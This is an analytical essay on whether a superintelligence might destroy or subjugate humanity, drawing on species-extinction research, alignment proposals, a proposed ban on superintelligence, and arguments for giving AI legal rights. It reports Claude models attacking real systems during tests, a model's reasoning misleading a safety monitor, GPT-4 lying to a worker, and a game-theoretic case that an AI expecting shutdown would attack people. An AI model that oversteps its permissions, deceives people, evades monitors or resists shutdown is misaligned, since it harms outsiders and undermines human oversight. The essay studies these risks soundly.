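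Biologists have a fairly good idea of which traits put a species at risk. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* (Weil, Lavergne and colleagues, 2025) lists a narrow diet or habitat, a small range, a small population, little ability to move or evolve, and a large body. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* explains that large animals tend to breed slowly, need a lot of space and attract hunters.

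By this list, people are in a fairly strong position. We are large and breed slowly, but there are eight billion of us, we eat almost anything, and clothes and heating let us live nearly anywhere. Those advantages make us hard to wipe out by building reservoirs and roads.

The advantages are weaker against the kinds of harm a superintelligence might do. A wide range protects a species from local disasters, but waste heat or a loss of sunlight would affect the whole range at once.

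### Bees and gut bacteria

Some weaker species do well because people rely on them. Honeybees pollinate crops, and bacteria in the human gut help digest food. Both are better analogies than ants for a possible future in which people are useful to machines.

Beekeepers breed queens by artificial insemination, truck hives from farm to farm, and often replace the honey they take with sugar syrup. Like farm animals, honeybees are fairly secure as a population but subjugated.

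Gut bacteria have more protection, because nobody knows how to build a gut that works equally well without them. Doctors still prescribe antibiotics that kill many of them when treating an infection seems more important. People also inherited their need for these bacteria and had no chance to design it away, whereas machines might design away their need for people.

### Gorillas under protection

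Gorillas are close relatives of humans and have most of the traits that put a species at risk. Pavoine, Bonsall and colleagues (2019), in *Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans on the tree of life*, note that every great ape species except ours is threatened with extinction. They tested whether being closely related to people in itself raises a mammal's risk and found no evidence that it does. Among primates, the clearest predictors were a small range and a large number of different threats. The danger to gorillas thus comes from where they live and what people do there, and nothing suggests that people have singled them out as rivals.

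But mountain gorillas have recovered under protection. Censuses in 2015 and 2018 put the world total at 1,063, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), and early results from a new census suggest a further rise. IUCN moved them from critically endangered to endangered in 2018.

allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) gives a starting point of about 300 in 1990. That probably exaggerates the recovery, because the Virunga Mountains alone held about that many at the time, and there were more gorillas in Uganda's Bwindi forest, where 459 of the 1,063 live.

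Joward Baluku, a Ugandan wildlife official, credits the mountain gorilla's recovery to conservation work that gives local people a reason to want gorillas nearby. Tourists pay to see the animals, and villages get a share of the money. Baluku still worries about climate change, fighting in the eastern Congo and diseases that gorillas catch from people. The eastern lowland gorilla, the mountain gorilla's closest relative, has not shared in the recovery. Rhein-Zeitung's *Zahl der Berggorillas in Zentral- und Ostafrika gewachsen* (2026) reports hopeful signs only for mountain gorillas.

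The recovery of mountain gorillas is the best example of a stronger group reversing the harm it has done to a weaker one, but the success is modest. There is one mountain gorilla for every 7.5 million people, and people decide where the gorillas may live and who may visit them. If a thousand humans survived in two reserves, few people would call that a recovery. Tourists pay to see gorillas because they find them fascinating, and as with horses kept for recreation, that motive may not carry over to machines.

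### Apes did not design people

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison with apes "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but do not control what happens to them. People's power over other species is also limited, and may owe as much to culture and technology as to intelligence. A person with no education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many places.

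Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people can control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. People choose the training data, test the results and decide which systems to release, so they can try to build machines that are not indifferent to human welfare.

The best reply is that people can control the process without controlling the result. Carlsmith grants that people's control may prove inadequate, and finds the parallel between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". The usual example is contraception. Evolution favoured whatever led our ancestors to have more children, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraceptives. Training may likewise reward one thing and produce a machine that pursues a different goal.

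Unlike evolution, engineers can look ahead, examine a system before releasing it and start again. The objection therefore refutes the argument that people must end up like gorillas because gorillas were once in our position, but it does not show that people will use their control well.

### Whether people could be like ants to any mind

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with ants because he thinks people are universal explainers. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand.

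The argument builds on the fact that a laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so a creature either has it, as people do, or lacks it, as ants do. If he is right, a superintelligence could be faster than us and remember more, but it could not have ideas that were permanently beyond us, and people could narrow the gap by using computers themselves.

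The weak point is the step from computing to understanding. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out every step of any program by hand, but might still not understand what the program was doing.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a similar view without discussing Deutsch. He finds it fairly plausible that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending what people understand. But to keep up with a superintelligence, people would have to be able to understand everything important eventually, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that they can. His example is quantum physics, which people still find very hard to grasp intuitively a century after its discovery.

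Conitzer's example of quantum theory is weaker than it looks, because physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions and to design lasers and computer chips, so they understand it in one important sense. Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, thinks quantum theory makes good sense if there are many parallel universes. Conitzer's general doubt is stronger than his example, because a creature that could not understand something might also be unable to tell that it was missing anything.

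The danger to people hardly depends on who is right, though. A chess player who loses to a computer can often understand every move afterwards, given enough time. A machine as fast as the one Harris imagined could act long before people had worked out what it was doing. Conitzer himself thinks an AI could be disastrous even if it were far ahead of us only in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and its general understanding were worse than ours. Europeans conquered the peoples of the Americas, whose minds were equal to their own.

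Deutsch's argument does weaken the comparison with ants in another way. If people can understand whatever a superintelligence understands, the superintelligence can explain an offer or a warning to them. Grace thinks the lack of such communication is why people don't trade with ants.

### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez considers a wider range of examples from nature than most people who compare humans with ants or gorillas. He argues that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of three arrangements, none of them catastrophic.

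- In mutual benefit, each side gains from the other. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the wolves catch rodents more easily there and the monkeys get some protection from other predators.
- In avoidance, each side finds it easier to keep away than to fight. Swimmers and divers move away from jellyfish, and nobody tries to exterminate them.
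- In indifference, the stronger side pays no attention to the weaker. People hardly ever think about plankton.

Brennan-Marquez then argues that superior capability would make it easier for AI to kill people, but also to avoid them and cooperate with them, so he sees no reason to expect the proportions to change. He accepts that indifference can be deadly when projects conflict, as it has been for many rainforest species, but thinks such cases are a small share of the total.

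The total is misleading because it includes a huge number of species that people hardly ever meet. Suppose a stronger group shares a planet with 1,000 species, and 980 of them live where it has no projects. If it wipes out 10 of the other 20, it has destroyed 1% of all species but 50% of those living where it has projects. Machines would probably first want the land people live on and the energy people use, so the 50% figure is more relevant to people.

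The claim about capability also fails when one side is far weaker. Suppose two groups want the same valley, and we measure effort and the value of land in the same units. If the stronger group settles elsewhere, the longer journey takes 10 units of effort and the land is worth 20 less, so the group loses 30 by avoiding conflict. Driving the others out would take 80, so it leaves them alone. If the group becomes ten times as capable, the journey takes 1 and the fight takes 8. The other land is still worth 20 less, so avoiding conflict would lose the group 21, and it takes the valley. Greater capability has made both choices easier, as Brennan-Marquez expects, but it has reduced the effort of fighting by far more than the loss from avoidance.

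Avoidance would still be the better choice if the other land were almost as good. In the example, it is better whenever the difference is worth less than 7. Machines that could easily move into space might be in that position, though probably not while all their factories were on Earth.

Brennan-Marquez's own explanation of why stronger groups avoid attacking weaker ones depends on the weaker side being able to hurt the stronger. Small, desperate groups often do surprising damage, so attacking them isn't worth it. This is a good reason for a criminal gang to leave its rivals alone, but it offers little protection to people who couldn't seriously harm a superintelligence. People hunted dangerous animals until none were left in places where the animals lived among farms and couldn't fight back effectively, as happened with wolves in Britain.

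Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. Brennan-Marquez suggests that machines might domesticate people, and that this could be good for us, as life with people has arguably been good for pet cats. People would still be subjugated in that case, even if they lived comfortably.

### From a comparison to a probability

One clear case is enough to prove that harm does not require hostility. A species of Bosnian spring snail disappeared after a reservoir flooded its home, though nobody was hostile to it. A machine therefore would not have to hate us to destroy us, and the many ant colonies that thrive do not change that.

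Estimating how likely a more capable group is to destroy or subjugate people takes much more evidence, because the estimate depends on which weaker species we are assumed to resemble. If we are like the bacteria beneath the seafloor, the danger is close to zero. It is higher if we are like birds, since about 11% of bird species are threatened, and higher still if we are like large land mammals, around half of which are already extinct, or the other great apes, all of which are threatened. The animal record doesn't show which comparison is right.

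Finding a weaker species whose situation perfectly matched ours would not solve the problem either, because the stronger group in nearly all these cases is humanity. Human appetites and kindness have affected thousands of species, but together these cases are only one example of how a dominant species behaves. They provide little evidence about how a machine with different needs and a different origin would behave.

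Carlsmith bases his estimate on a series of claims about AI, not on a comparison with chimpanzees. He gives a probability to each claim, such as that people will have strong reasons to build systems that plan, and that those systems will seek power. He put the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and more than 10% by May 2022. An estimate that can double in about a year is not very reliable, but critics can at least challenge it one claim at a time.

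## Building AI that cares about weaker beings

People, unlike the apes, can try to choose what the stronger group will want. They can make a machine obedient, so that a rule stops it from harming people even if it gives their welfare no weight. That would contradict the fourth premise, that nothing stops the stronger group. People can also make the machine care about them, which would raise w, the weight it gives to the harm it does, and make the premise of indifference false.

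### Obedience to people

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. Under the code, which Gibson (2026) summarises in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, people matter more than AI. A model may not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people, or expand the goals its operator set. Any other AI it delegates work to must accept the same limits. Some prohibitions, such as the one on helping with weapons of mass destruction, apply whatever users or operators want. Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

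Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and calls controlling them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). The best reason to rank control above every other aim is that people can repair a machine's other faults only while it lets them. A machine that had learned to value expressions of gratitude instead of people's welfare, as in Soares's example, would be dangerous, but if it accepted shutdown, its makers could switch it off and try again.

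Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* also proposes limiting what AI systems can do. They would mostly specialise in particular problems and have little autonomy. A system that can only design drugs is less able to overpower people, whatever its goals.

A model must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). This is meant to stop AI from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Suppose a model completes 60% of its tasks if it keeps the rules and 90% if it breaks them. Training that rewards only completed tasks will favour breaking the rules. Now suppose each completed task gets a reward of 1, but inspectors notice a breach with probability q and cancel the reward. The average reward is then 0.9 × (1 − q) for breaking the rules and 0.6 for keeping them. Keeping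 them gives the higher reward only if inspectors notice more than a third of breaches.

Perfect obedience would only stop an AI from harming people in pursuit of its own goals. An obedient AI would still flood an inhabited valley if the people authorised to command it told it to, just as loggers have cleared the Awá's forest with chainsaws they fully control. The safety of everyone without that authority would depend on who held it and how much those people cared about the rest.

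### Machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of something much cleverer than they are. In a talk in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI would soon want to stay alive and gain more control, whatever its other goals. He proposed giving it "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it. His reason was that a baby controlling its mother is the only case we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He has since said that people can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie (2026)).

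Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. But he also thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. Giving AI a maternal instinct is his plan in case nobody stops its development.

Hinton expects the instinct to last because most of these machines would not want us to die, and so would not want to remove it. This is plausible, since an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. But a machine with a flawed instinct, such as wanting people to remain helpless, would protect it just as firmly and, unlike an obedient machine, would have a reason to resist correction. Hinton also says only that *most* of the machines would keep the instinct, so the caring ones would have to restrain the others.

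Mothers evolved an instinct to care for their children because children carry their mothers' genes. Such care can be narrow. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males. An AI shares no genes with people, so its makers would have to produce the instinct in some other way. Hinton says he doesn't know how to do this, according to Entrepreneur.

A baby can get its mother to feed and comfort it, but she decides where it lives and what it may do. People who depended on a superintelligence in this way would be safe and perhaps happy, but subjugated. Unlike children, who grow up and take charge of their own lives, they might never catch up with the superintelligence.

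### Care for all sentient life

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs Safe Superintelligence, prefers an AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested that this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about people, because the AI will be sentient too. He thinks people feel empathy, even for animals, because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. He expects other minds to work this way too, because it is the most efficient method.

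Yudkowsky counts the same habit among the accidents that made humans kind. The disagreement is over whether a very different mind would find the habit efficient. Human brains are so alike that people can guess what others feel by imagining themselves in their place. A superintelligence might predict people without doing this, as an engineer predicts how a bridge will behave. Understanding feelings is also not enough to produce kindness, since a good con artist understands them very well. An AI that wasn't sentient would have no feelings of its own to generalise from.

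The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them, so making AI care about sentient life is a poor way to keep people in control. With one quadrillion AIs, eight billion people would make up eight millionths of all sentient beings. Greenblatt thinks a billionth of all resources would more than preserve the earth's environment, and an equal share for people would be 8,000 times that. So people could survive comfortably, but they would have almost no influence if each being had one vote.

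People might not get an equal share, however. Suppose the land and energy needed to support one person could run 100 digital minds with equally good lives. An AI that only added up welfare could then increase the total by replacing people with digital minds. People would again need the AI to have a moral objection to killing those who already exist.

Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best aim and offered it as one idea for a shortlist. He added that we might not like the results if an extremely powerful system pursued such an aim single-mindedly. He would like to limit the power of the strongest systems, though he isn't sure how.

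Sutskever also sees a problem with giving everyone an obedient AI. It might earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's interests in politics and send back a short report, to which the owner replies "Great, keep it up". He calls this precarious because the owner no longer takes part. The only lasting solution he offers, which he says he doesn't like, is for people to become partly AI, so that they understand whatever their AIs understand.

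Like Hinton, Sutskever does not have a method for making a machine care. He finds it easy to see how evolution made us want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical that the body can detect. But we also care whether other people respect us, which no sense organ can detect. He once wondered whether genes direct us to care about activity at a particular place in the brain. He rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop the usual regions in the other half. Evolution shows that a mind can be made to care reliably about something abstract, but this took a very long series of trials in which the species could survive the failures.

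### How present models treat the powerless

Experiments can show how today's models treat someone who cannot retaliate. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. The second player has no say, so the first can't be giving to avoid punishment.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave several models the instructions from experiments on people. The models often preferred a fair split, but slight changes in the wording significantly affected their decisions.

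A player that splits money evenly is probably following a rule about fairness rather than acting on slight care for the other player. Suppose a player values each dollar the other receives as much as w dollars of its own. If it maximizes the total value, it keeps everything when w is below 1 and gives everything away when w is above 1.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of the game that can help separate these motives. The model has $100, but the other player receives only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up.

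| Motive | Amount given up | Model keeps | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| Always give half | $50 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Add up the values, with w below 4 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

In other versions, the instructions describe the model as a "generous" or "egoistic" decision maker. If the model follows them, its gift is better evidence of the role it is playing than of any lasting concern for others.

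Mood can also affect how much a model gives. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared models in a neutral state with models steered towards sadness. Models that reason before answering gave more from pots of $5 to $15 when "sad", as people tend to do. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that answer directly.

A more serious weakness of all these games is that the model has no use for the money. It loses nothing by being generous, so the conflict premise is false in these experiments. A very small w, or just a habit of giving polite answers, would be enough to produce generous choices.

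Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, found that when asked directly, AI models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did, but more often chose to save one human over several animals. The models also readily made excuses for harming farmed animals, though not other animals. When the researchers described an animal as having greater mental abilities than a human, the models tended to favour the animal. This suggests that the models may value beings partly by their intelligence. A superintelligence that did the same would favour other machines over people.

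In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They inferred from these choices how much each model valued each outcome. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

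The ten-to-one figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an extreme rate can come from a slight preference in a model that gives little weight to the number of people saved. The researchers assumed that the value of saving N people from a country is a × ln N + b, where a measures how much numbers matter and b how much the model favours that country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. A difference in b of 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one when a = 0.1, but about 1.3 to one when a = 1. Giving little weight to numbers would still be a bad trait in a machine that had to decide whether to harm one person or a million.

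### Break-ins during tests

Models have also harmed outsiders in the real world. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of text. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. The incidents involved seven runs by four models, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

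Anthropic found that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased. They kept trying to complete the exercise even when this could do harm, and they ignored or misread evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no cooperation between them.

Better information should stop a reckless system but not an indifferent one. In the three incidents it studied closely, Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through and changing the evidence.

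- An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real. In most of the repeated runs, however, it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that it had no permission.
- Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to admit that it might do real harm when the evidence was clearer, but this hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

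Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission, although it had been willing to attack a company it knew was real. Obedience restrained it better than care did, which supports Microsoft's decision to put human control first. Mythos 5 was closer to indifferent, though it eventually stopped.

Biased reasoning is a danger even in a machine that cares. In the notation used earlier, if the machine persuades itself that nobody is there, it sets H, the harm it expects to do, to zero, and its w then makes no difference, however large. Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy doing the exercise had been. Working towards the goal seems to have distorted that copy's judgement.

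The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor, an AI that reads another model's reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the incident.

### From these models to much stronger ones

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other incidents as serious. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The rate is this low mostly because models were rarely in these circumstances, so it is a poor guide to how they would behave in them. When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

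Anthropic had not tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. This is a serious problem for predicting how a superintelligence would behave, because it would face choices that no present model has faced. No test can give a model a real chance to take everything without anyone being able to stop it. The recreated exercises are also limited because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

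The incidents are good evidence that a model can do harm without hostility and that its makers may release it without noticing the fault. The lower rates in newer models, and Anthropic's finding that extra training reduced biased reasoning, are evidence that developers can improve this behaviour. But we can infer little from either the harm or the improvement about a system that understands its makers better than they understand it.

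### Seven ways for people to serve ants

Conitzer asks whether people could choose a good motive for a superintelligence even if they knew how to install it. Such a machine would have options nobody has imagined, so instructions based on human ideas might not fit them. Because people can't give examples of options they could never imagine, Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs by seven of these humans. The humans have to do what the ants want in terms the ants could understand, which may differ from what we would think is good for ants.

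1. **Immediate tasks.** The humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. This stands for an AI that does only the jobs people can describe. The humans never develop science, so when a disease kills the ants, they don't know what to do.
2. **A reward to maximise.** The humans feel great satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants in order to kill them. The ants would be better off without humans, but they could not have forbidden the farms because they have no concept of one.
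3. **Copying approved actions.** The humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they help the ants only in the old ways. An AI might behave like this if it learned from demonstrations, or if it could not act on theories that people didn't understand. The humans soon identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. With fewer ants to serve, they have more time for research.
4. **Answering questions.** The humans may inform the ants but not intervene. Conitzer compares this with the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose. The humans manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease, and the fungus spreads.
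5. **Recognisable actions.** The humans may use their own theories as long as the ants can recognise what they do. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use a medicine against the fungus. Many colonies collapse.
6. **Sacred concepts.** The humans may do anything except change the ant hill and other parts of the ants' surroundings. They fill planet after planet with people working to protect the ants from disease, volcanoes and the ageing of the sun. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, but the rule forbids it.
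7. **What the ants would want.** A council tries to work out what the ants would choose if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some of them through space at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. This resembles Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. But ants that understood space travel would be very different animals, so the question may have no answer. If the council chose to maximise pleasure minus pain instead, it would be following its own ideas about what is good for ants.

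Some of these failures are worse than others. The disease in memoirs 1, 3, 4 and 5 would have killed the ants even without humans, so those designs waste an opportunity but don't make the stronger group dangerous. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for some of these results, as long as they admit what they are giving up. Many people would gladly accept a superintelligence that was merely less useful than it could be. But it would be hard to keep it that way, because people would be tempted to let it act directly once it could cure diseases that they couldn't.

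The anteater farms are the most worrying case because the ants cannot tell that the humans are doing anything wrong. People can see what is wrong with turning the world into paperclips and can try to prevent it, but the ants would notice only that anteaters keep appearing and that humans keep rescuing ants from them. The power to switch the humans off would therefore not help the ants. Similarly, a rule that a machine must accept shutdown protects people only if they can tell that something has gone wrong and that the machine is responsible.

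If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything, a superintelligence could explain its equivalent of an anteater farm to us, but it would have to want to.

### More modest machines and moral truth

Conitzer thinks many researchers working on these designs may have a more modest AI in mind, even if they talk about superintelligence. It might, for example, imitate people extremely well with only a shallow understanding. People could still give it useful instructions, and it could be dangerous enough to need them, so he does not conclude that the researchers are wasting their time.

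Another possibility is an AI that is not a superintelligence but could build one. Its makers might only need to stop it from doing so. If they wanted its help in choosing the superintelligence's motives, it would probably know as little as they did about how the world looks to such a mind. Conitzer also considers an AI that understands the physical world far better than people do but has no idea what it is like to be human. People could keep telling this AI things it needed to know, which the ants in the seventh memoir could not do.

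Conitzer offers no survey to support this charitable guess about what researchers have in mind, but his warning does not depend on it. The designs engineers can build and test today are generally the ones he considers least likely to work for a superintelligence, so success with present models is weak evidence that the same methods will keep working.

For true superintelligence, he thinks much depends on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. If it is true, a superintelligence would probably be better than people at discovering what is right. It might then act accordingly, either naturally or because its training pushed it to, and people would not have to specify every detail. If moral realism is false, the machine has no moral truth to follow where its instructions are incomplete, so mistakes like the anteater farms are harder to avoid.

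But a machine that did the right thing might not protect us. Conitzer imagines that the right thing is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. A perfectly moral machine would do this even if people told it not to, whereas an obedient one would not.

Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. He takes some encouragement from computer science, where researchers often find useful approximate solutions to problems they don't expect to solve exactly in a reasonable time. People might do the same here with help from AI that is not yet superhuman, or by thinking about the problem for a long time, if they can avoid a race to build superintelligence first.

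## Rights, deals, deterrence and refusing to build

Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence care about people or reliably obey them, so some proposals aim to protect people whatever its goals are. The simplest is not to build one, which would make the capability premise false.

### A ban on superintelligence

A ban on building superintelligence would, if everyone obeyed it, prevent every harm such a machine could do, including harms nobody has thought of. People could lift the ban later if they found a safe way to build one, but they could not undo an extinction. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes the US senator as saying that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

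In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise the bill they introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency writes safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and their companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill's definition of superintelligence is unusually broad. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" people across a wide range of tasks, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), reports that GPT-4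 showed this ability in early safety tests. It tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind when the worker asked why it needed help. Read literally, the bill could therefore outlaw models that people already use.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by 2 December 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. President Trump, who has said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins", could still veto it.

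Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wants a "more measured approach".

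One objection to an American pause is that other countries would carry on building. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. But the bill tells the government to seek such agreements. If the United States leads China "by a lot", as Trump says, it could also pause for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind. And winning the race would do the winner little good if it could not control the machine it had built.

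A lasting ban on superintelligence needs almost perfect compliance. Suppose ten groups could build one, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in any year despite the ban. The chance that none of them builds one in ten years is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If inspections cut each group's yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance that none does rises to about 90%. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make advanced chips and the large data centres that use them. Inspection gets harder as better methods reduce the computing needed to build a given AI.

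The other main objection is that people would lose the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year delay meant losing a machine that would have prevented half of those deaths, 300 million people would die who might have lived, nearly 4% of everyone alive. Judged by those deaths alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 4 percentage points. It could do that if the risk is as high as Levin fears, but not if the whole risk is 1%.

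Two considerations lower that threshold. First, Casar says the bill would not stop all AI, so weaker systems could still produce some of the medical advances. Second, future generations matter. A ten-year delay would shrink the reachable universe by only about one part in 550 million, so people who care mostly about the distant future should accept a delay for even a tiny reduction in risk.

### Property and contracts for AI

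Salib and Goldstein consider what the law could do if companies build misaligned AI anyway. They have in mind systems that plan ahead and have some chance of defeating humanity, but would take a serious risk by trying.

Under present law, the company that makes such an AI owns it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will back the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disempower everyone who might help shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

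| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For people, this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

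Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose that right led people to exploit the AI less harshly, so that an obedient AI got 1,500 and people got 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get it only 1,000, and people would get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

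But this peace depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack brought in 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient. They would then keep less than 3,000 for themselves, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would attack. The AI would also doubt the promise, because everything it gained from the right would come out of people's share.

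Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI the rights companies already have to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal against either side. No court could enforce a general promise not to attack, because the courts might not survive a breach. Small contracts avoid this problem and leave both sides better off. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

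In this calculation, a distant trade is worth as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, all the trades together are worth 3,000, so the AI attacks. Frequent trading would bring δ closer to 1, because little time would pass between trades.

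The 5,000 must also include everything the winner could ever produce with what it seized. If a machine could run captured mines and farms by itself, the gains from attacking might grow as fast as the gains from trade.

Trust is a further problem, because attacking is still the best response to an expected attack. Suppose lasting trade is worth V to the AI, and that it puts the chance that people will keep the peace at p. It can expect pV from trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) from attacking. If V is above 5,000, it trades when

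p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

When the AI's payoff from mutual peace (V) is 6,000, peace is its better choice only if it thinks people are more likely to keep the peace than to attack, but when V is 14,000, a 10% chance that they will keep it is enough. Legal rights could raise the AI's estimate of that chance (p) by showing that people intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan to give AIs rights fails once people have nothing to offer. They think an AI short of computer chips might keep hiring people, who don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". If an AI could defeat people easily and with almost no loss to itself, giving it rights would make no difference.

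Property could also help an AI prepare an attack. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, and suggest that an AI should lose its other rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. They doubt that rights would turn many safe systems into threats, because an AI that needed only a little more money could probably get it anyway by persuading people to help. But an AI could build up a large sum unnoticed much more easily by earning it legally than by stealing it.

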